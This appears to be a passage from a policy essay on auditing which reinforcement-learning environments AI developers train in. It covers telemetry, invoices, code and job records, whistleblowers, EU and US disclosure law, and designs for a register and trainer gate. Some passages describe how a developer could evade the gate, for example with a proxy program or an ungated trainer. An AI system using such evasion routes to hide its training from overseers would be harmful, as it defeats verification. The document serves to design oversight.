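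Power meters for a whole building have a similar problem. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm of ordinary training, in which thousands of chips calculate together and pause about once a second to exchange results. In simulated data, their method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Reinforcement learning may spend minutes on rollouts between updates, so its rhythm could fall outside the range they searched. Large batches of inference can also be regular enough to trigger the alarm.

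Network traffic may offer a better clue, but this is still a guess. Sarbakysh and Moskvin compared two connected machines and found that training sent about a gigabyte a second between them, while inference averaged about ten kilobytes a second. Inference exceeded their proposed traffic limit only when a machine loaded the model at the start. Reinforcement learning, which they didn't test either, requires the machines that produce rollouts to load new weights repeatedly. A full copy of a 106-billion-parameter model, stored at two bytes per parameter, is 212 gigabytes. A machine that claims to serve customers but reloads its model every few minutes would be worth inspecting.

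*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending a chip puzzles and timing its answers, for cases where an inspector trusts neither the chip nor the computer it sits in. A slow answer suggests the chip is busy with something else. Like the other sensors, this method can show activity but can't show whether the training environment is an arithmetic quiz or a broken web server.

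### Invoices and contracts

Payments for tasks can be easier to trace than the computing used to train on them. Erdil and colleagues predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars for each task, arguing that it makes no sense to run cheap tasks on expensive chips. At $2,000 each, 1,500 tasks would cost $3 million, about four times the cost of the computing that fell within the margin of error. An auditor would expect to see a contract for that amount.

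The contract is also more informative than a power reading. It should name the seller and the product, and it may specify the number of tasks, the delivery dates and the format. The inspector can then ask the seller for its delivery records and compare them with the contract. Kourabi and Patel count only a few dozen sellers, so an inspector could contact them all. Exclusive contracts probably include confidentiality terms, which a rule would have to override.

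Related bills are also worth checking, such as those for rented sandboxes, tasks written by experts, or another company's model output to use as examples. A large sandbox bill with no matching entry in the declaration is a good reason to ask questions, though none of these payments proves that training took place.

Purchase records have limits. Developers reuse what they buy, so the inspector needs old invoices too. Prices vary widely, and a handful of cloned websites with hundreds of tasks each would hardly stand out in a large company's accounts. The developer may also have bought an environment only to test finished models. There is no invoice for an environment that the developer built itself or downloaded for free.

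### Searching the code

An inspector looking for in-house environments should start with the trainer, because it needs text and scores from every environment, whatever the environment's format. The inspector should find all code that sends data to the trainer and trace the scores back to their source. This would find custom code and could also reveal live products used for training. The search should also cover the files used for supervised fine-tuning and the teacher models used for distillation.

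The version control history may still contain environments that have since been deleted. The inspector can also compare the repositories with the cluster's job records, which should show who started each job and which code it ran. If a job ran code that isn't in any repository the inspector has seen, that is a definite lead.

Code shows what a developer could have run, but only the logs connect it to a particular model. The developer also decides, at least at first, which repositories to open. Training code is among a company's most valuable secrets, so few companies would let a foreign inspector browse it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides might one day examine sensitive material and reveal only the answer to an agreed question, though they caution that this depends on favourable developments in AI. Inspectors could ask such a system whether any code sends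 scores to the trainer from an undeclared environment.

### Asking the people who built it

An engineer who spent three months building an environment will know its name, what it trained agents to do and roughly when the training took place, and no sensor can supply all of that information. Baker and colleagues list the staff likely to know about undeclared work in a known data centre: the researchers and engineers who did it, the managers who ordered it and the people who run the cluster. For hidden data centres, they add finance, procurement and legal staff, and suppliers.

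Employees can say whether their employer's declaration includes their own work, even though most couldn't say whether it is complete. Baker and colleagues describe a way to ask them without exposing the developer's other records. The developer puts its records on a computer in a supervised room. An employee reads the parts about their own work, while representatives of both sides watch from where they can't see the screen. For agent training, the employee would look up each environment they had built or used. The inspector could also ask whether the employee's team had sent any data or scores to a trainer, which would cover live products too.

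Some people will speak only if their employer can't find out. Under the same proposal, the developer would regularly send relevant staff to a building that the inspector controls. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a person with something to report wouldn't stand out. Rewards may help too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which Baker and colleagues cite, reported awards of about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023 and pays them 10–30% of the resulting fines. To discourage false reports, Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when the inspector can confirm the allegation independently.

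Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, and point to their long record in other fields. Baker and colleagues consider the effect unclear, since it depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. They had in mind large projects with hundreds of staff. Building a hidden environment with 1,500 tasks might take only a few people, and perhaps fewer now that AI agents build many environments. An inspector can therefore rely less on somebody reporting a small omission than a large one.

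### Which omissions each method could expose

| Evidence | Omissions it could expose | Does it identify the environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | a large undeclared run, whatever its format | no |
| Chip readings and power probes | weight updates on chips declared as idle or serving customers, including fine-tuning on recorded attempts | no |
| Network traffic | possibly, machines that keep loading new weights | no |
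| Purchase records | private purchases | usually the product, but not whether a model trained on it |
| Code and job records | custom code, environments created outside the usual tracking, distillation from undeclared teachers, and tasks hidden under a broad name | yes, if the inspector sees the right code |
| Staff | any of these, as well as training on a live product | yes, if someone who knows is willing to talk |

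The first three rows can reveal undeclared training without identifying the environment or even showing that the model used tools. They still help narrow the search. Suppose the accounts for November leave 400,000 chip-hours unexplained, and power readings suggest weight updates on one group of machines from the 12th to the 15th. The inspector can ask for the job records for those machines and dates, find the code that ran, and interview the people who started the jobs. Without the readings, the inspector would have to search a month of records from 10,000 chips.

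The search is least likely to find small environments built in-house. If three loyal engineers built one and trained a model on it for 300 chip-hours, there would be no invoice, and the accounts would still balance. The inspector would find out only if they came across the code or one of the engineers told them.

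## Choosing what developers must declare, and in what form

Whether those three engineers broke a rule depends on its wording. A duty to declare "OpenEnv environments" wouldn't cover their work if they wrote the training loop themselves. A duty to describe "training data", which Europe and California already impose, might not cover it either, because the model wrote most of the text it learned from.

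### What the law asks now

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of this summary. It covers every stage from pre-training to fine-tuning and alignment, but its sections are organized by data source, and an environment such as `web-server-repair` fits none of them well.

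The section on synthetic data covers training on the outputs of *another* AI model, but in reinforcement learning a model learns mostly from its own attempts. If contractors wrote the 400 faults, these probably belong under "other sources of data", where one truthful sentence about system administration might be enough. If the developer bought the tasks privately, it would describe their content and language in general terms.

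A developer wouldn't have to name a public environment either. It must name a public dataset only if the dataset exceeds 3% of all the public data of that type used in training. If the public text came to 10 trillion tokens, the threshold would be 300 billion. SWE-Gym's 2,438 tasks, at a generous 20,000 tokens each, would come to about 49 million tokens, roughly 1/6,000 of the threshold.

The template covers recorded attempts better. A developer that trains on another model's output must name that model if it is on the market. It must also say whether it trained on customers' interactions and describe the products involved. An inspector could use both answers, but neither would show which tools the model had.

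The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls for more detail from its signatories, but not in public. In its *Model Documentation Form*, a developer describes the main stages of training and what the model "is designed to optimise for", in a recommended 400 words. An honest description of a model trained in ten thousand environments would have to mention reinforcement learning, but it could leave out every environment. The developer also provides evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a secure hash, so European regulators already use hashes to identify finished models.

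Since 1 January 2026, California's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) has required developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, including a high-level summary of the datasets (California Legislature, *Civil Code section 3111*). The law firm Goodwin (2025) reads "data" and "datasets" as covering any item used to train the system. On that reading, a file of tasks counts, and perhaps a grading script does too, but few people would call a running Linux machine a dataset.

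Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that three bills before the US Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering environments. It would let the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to set and obey limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Environments are such an input, and CAISI could hardly enforce a limit on them without a list of them. In their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promise more transparency in general terms.

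The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A regulator might require developers to list their training environments as a condition of approval, though Hashim and colleagues mention no such condition. In the July text of the U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which its sponsor has since revised, the definition of a frontier model explicitly counts computing used for reinforcement learning towards a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

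An earlier bill would extend the data approach to the whole country. According to LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094* (2026), developers of the largest models would have to disclose their training data sources under rules written by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The text before the U.S. Congress also refers to a machine-readable format, which existing environment manifests could help provide.

| Law or bill | Status | Reinforcement-learning environments |
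|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | in force; enforcement began in August 2026 | not named; partly implied, as commissioned or purchased data |
| EU Model Documentation Form | for signatories of the code | not named; implied by the account of training stages |
| California's AB 2013 | in force | implied on a broad reading of "data" |
| SAFE AI Act | discussion draft | implied by the power over "inputs" |
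| MONITOR Act | bill | no mention in Hashim and colleagues' account |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | bill, since revised | reinforcement learning named, for its computing; no mention of environments in that definition |
| H.R. 8094 | bill | implied, if the FTC counts tasks as training data |

### Four ways to write the duty

A law written with environments in mind could take one of four forms:

- A *format rule* makes developers declare every environment that uses a format named in the law, such as OpenEnv.
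- An *effect rule* makes them declare any code whose output changes a model's weights, whatever its format.
- A *trainer gate* makes the trainer refuse any environment whose digest isn't in a register.
- An *internal register* is a complete list that the developer keeps on its own premises and opens to inspectors, who must keep it confidential.

Suppose a developer trains a model in four ways in one month. It trains the model on a bug-repair environment from a public hub. It uses a folder of its own scripts, which have no `reset` or `step` function, to train the model to repair web servers. It lets the model practise on the calendar server that its paying customers use through MCP, and trains on the results. Finally, it fine-tunes the model on 50,000 recorded attempts by an older agent.

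| Case | Format rule | Effect rule | Trainer gate | Internal register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hub environment | declared | declared | registered before the run | listed |
| In-house shell environment | missed | declared | registered, if the developer uses the gated trainer | listed |
| Production tool server | declared only if the law names MCP | declared | no digest for the live service itself | listed, with dates and a saved tool list |
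| Recorded agent attempts | missed | declared, if "output" includes old recordings | missed, unless the gate also checks data files | listed, if the register covers data |

The format rule gives the worst results. It doesn't cover the shell environment, which provides the sort of training that a tool-only rule would forbid. It also doesn't cover the recorded attempts, even if the older agent made all of them in OpenEnv, because a file of transcripts isn't an environment. If the law names MCP, it covers the calendar server, but read literally it also covers thousands of tool servers that have never been used in training. Lawmakers could limit the duty to servers used in training, but they would then be defining environments by their effect.

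A format rule would also encourage developers to abandon the format. If a declaration takes an engineer a day and removing the common interface takes an hour, even a company with nothing to hide would have a reason to remove it. The developers most likely to keep it would be those that publish their environments and need other people to be able to run them. The regulator would therefore collect entries mainly for software that anyone can already download, and the law would discourage developers from sharing more of it.

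The format rule's one real advantage is certainty. A lawyer can search the code to check whether a program uses OpenEnv, but deciding whether it "changes a model's weights" takes judgement. An effect rule could keep some of that certainty by presuming that anything in a listed format that appears in a training configuration is an environment, unless the developer shows otherwise. Anything else would count if it had the effect defined in the rule.

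### Narrowing the effect rule

Taken literally, "any code whose output changes a model's weights" includes the web crawler, the script that removes duplicate pages and the driver software for the chips. A list that long would bury the environments. A narrower duty might require a developer to record every program, service or file that did one of the following, if the result contributed to a change in the model's weights:

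1. responded to a model's actions during an attempt;
2. scored an attempt;
3. supplied records of an agent's attempts for a model to imitate.

This wording covers even an arithmetic quiz with no tools, because the answers were scored. It is deliberately broad. If developers had to declare only agentic environments, each would decide for itself where agentic training begins, and the inspector would never see the borderline cases. Even a quiz with a hundred thousand questions needs only one entry.

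The rule also needs to define "contributed", because in GRPO even failed attempts, which the model isn't meant to copy, affect the weights. The wording on records needs a lower limit, since ordinary web pages sometimes contain agent transcripts. The rule could restrict that wording to files that the developer knows consist mainly of such records.

If a model was distilled from another, its entry should name the teacher model and refer to the teacher's own register, because the student's record wouldn't show the environments the teacher was trained in. The EU template already includes a similar request for a link to the summary of any marketed model that produced synthetic data.

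The rule would still miss a developer who trained twenty versions of a model, tested them all in an undeclared shell environment and kept the best. The environment would influence which weights the developer released without changing any of them. A single selection matters little, because it conveys at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits of information from the tests, while the 19,200 attempts at `web-server-repair` could convey up to 19,200 bits if each simply passed or failed. But a developer who repeated the selection 500 times, making new variants of the winner each time, could pass on over 2,000 bits, which amounts to training by another method. The rule could ignore a single selection and cover repeated ones.

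### The gate as a recorder

A trainer gate appears stricter than a declaration because it acts before training. At the start of a run, the trainer would compute each environment's composite identity, look it up in the register, and stop if it was missing. The gate doesn't depend on an environment's format, so it works for the shell scripts as well as for the hub environment.

It works poorly for the calendar server, because the developer could register only a substitute, such as a saved tool list. If the gate compared the saved list with the current one, an engineer who added a calendar tool for customers could unintentionally stop a training run. Without that comparison, the gate would not detect even a complete change to the server.

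A developer could exploit the same weakness to evade the gate by registering a small program that only passes messages to and from a network address. The program's digest would stay the same even if the machine at that address switched from running a quiz to running a hacking exercise. The gate would therefore have to reject programs that fetch their tasks or tools from unregistered sources.

A developer could also run a different trainer with no gate. Baker and colleagues discuss security features in AI chips that might one day help verify which code a chip runs, but they expect that such measures could be circumvented until research advances substantially. For now, a gate would be much better at preventing developers from forgetting a declaration than at preventing deliberate deception.

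If the gate adds missing entries to the register automatically instead of waiting for a regulator's approval, researchers can keep trying new environments without delay, and their work is recorded as they go. Developers use much of their computing power for experiments, so a system that required an official to approve each variant would probably either stop the research or become a formality.

An internal register needs the effect rule to define what belongs on it. All four cases then get an entry. Large developers probably already hold much of the information in the catalogues that run their training platforms. The best design is therefore a combination in which the effect rule defines what to record, the gate writes most of the entries, and the register holds them. The common formats would be one accepted way to write an entry.

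Nobody can guarantee that such a register is complete, but the law can make an omission an offence in itself. An inspector who found an unlisted environment wouldn't have to prove that the training in it broke another rule. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that an agreement could define refusing to cooperate as a violation of its procedures. To encourage honest corrections, the law could waive the penalty for entries that a developer adds before an inspector asks about them. After that, the fines need to be large enough to deter omissions. For the EU's public summary, fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

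### OpenEnv and the pace of standards

Even if formats are optional, a regulator has to decide which ones to accept, and formats change quickly. For example, when Hugging Face announced OpenEnv's committee in June 2026, it had nine members, including Nvidia, Prime Intellect and Mercor, which sells environments. OpenEnv now lists eleven, with Microsoft and RadixArk added. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google aren't members. The committee coordinates technical decisions and release plans through a public code repository, and anyone may propose changes.

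The June announcement also took rewards and training loops out of the project's scope. This makes sense for engineers, because they can connect existing libraries without replacing them, but it means that a regulator can't rely on the standard to find out what an environment rewards, which is one of the most important facts about it.

Environment standards can also change faster than governments write and enforce rules. The European Commission began consulting on its template in July 2024, published it a year later and gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. OpenEnv changed both its governance and its scope within eight months of its launch, and its developers still call it experimental. In the United States, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, by which time a format named in the Act might have few users.

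The law should list the facts developers must declare, such as tools, turn limits and rewards, and leave the regulator to publish a separate list of formats that can record them. If a new version of a format drops rewards, the developer would add them in a second file. A law could instead refer to "OpenEnv as its committee defines it from time to time", which would keep the reference current. Under that wording, however, the June decision would have reduced a legal duty to report rewards, although the committee was only deciding how to organise some software. Companies on the committee would also help set the terms of their own regulation.

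The AI Act already sets the requirement, a "sufficiently detailed summary", separately from the template, which the Commission can revise without amending the Act. H.R. 8094 would similarly leave the details to the FTC.

### Who sees the list

A list of a company's training environments reveals what it hopes its next model will do. If a rival saw forty new environments for designing computer chips, it could guess the product months before the launch. Developers already pay sellers several times the normal price to keep purchased environments exclusive, which suggests their objection to disclosure is at least partly sincere.

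The EU's public summary protects developers' secrets by leaving out most of the detail. Developers report the size of their training text as one of three ranges, the middle one running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They don't disclose the mix of sources, and they name privately bought datasets only if the public already knows about them. This level of detail suits a document that rivals can read, but it would be almost useless for checking a training run.

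The documentation form is a better example to follow. Developers keep the information ready and give it to the EU's AI Office only when the office asks, for a stated purpose and under confidentiality rules. Companies that build on the developer's model receive some of the form's contents without asking, but not the account of how the model was trained. Since nobody outside the company has to see that account until the office asks, a developer could rewrite it just before handing it over. A register can avoid this if the developer sends the regulator a dated digest of the whole list every week. The regulator can't read the entries from the digest, but an inspector can later use it to check that nobody has altered the old ones.

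Different readers could then see different amounts:

| Reader | What they see |
|---|---|
| The public | broad ranges for the number of environments and tasks, and whether customers' sessions contributed |
| The regulator's files | weekly digests |
| Inspectors at the developer's premises | every entry, and the code and tasks for the entries they choose |
| A treaty partner | answers to questions agreed in advance |

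Keeping the readable list on the developer's premises also addresses Baker and colleagues' warning that verification could centralise information and power. A single government file describing every frontier developer's training would be an obvious target for spies. The regulator could hold the digests without creating such a file.

For rival states, even a supervised visit may reveal too much. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes systems that would check a narrow claim, such as that training follows agreed code and data, without revealing the weights or the data. Amodo builds hardware for this purpose, so it has a commercial interest, and its system is still a pilot. The states might agree to check whether any entry in the register combines a shell tool with a turn limit above one. The result would be useful only if other evidence showed that the register was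 complete.

Within one country, people to read the declarations may be in place sooner. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills rely on independent verification organisations. Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. A private audit firm might work for two rival developers, so the confidentiality duty would have to apply to individual auditors as well as to their firms.

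### What it costs a small developer

A register imposes some costs that are the same for small and large developers. Suppose software, legal advice and an annual audit cost $150,000. That is 0.015% of the budget of a developer that spends $1 billion a year on environments, but 10% for a start-up that spends $1.5 million. The start-up may well give up on training agents.

Lawmakers usually handle this with thresholds. The requirements in the July version of the FRONTIER Act vary with the developer's size, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Under the EU template, smaller companies need to list fewer of the websites they copied. H.R. 8094 would apply only to models with more than 10 million monthly users, so it would not cover a powerful agent that a company uses internally.

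Thresholds based on computing need care, because agent training can use very little computing. Li, Wang and colleagues trained a coding agent in 321 chip-hours. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, the run used about 4.6 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly 1/200,000 of the 10²⁶ threshold. A rule that counted only the developer's own computing would exempt thousands of such runs, including those that started from very capable models released by someone else.

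The July text of the FRONTIER Act counts the original training run as well as later reinforcement learning. On one reading, a start-up that spent an afternoon training a large downloaded model would become a "frontier developer" with all the duties that follow. A fairer arrangement would base whether a developer needs a register on the model's whole history, and how much auditing it faces on the company's size. The start-up would record the same facts as a large laboratory but might face an audit only if an inspector had a reason to ask for one.

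Common formats would help small developers most, because they are more likely to train with public libraries, while the largest developers build their own systems and can afford staff to document them. OpenEnv connects the harness, environment and trainer, so it would be a convenient place to add code that writes a register entry whenever a run loads an environment. A small developer would still have to add the reward from whichever library defined it and record anything it trained on outside OpenEnv.
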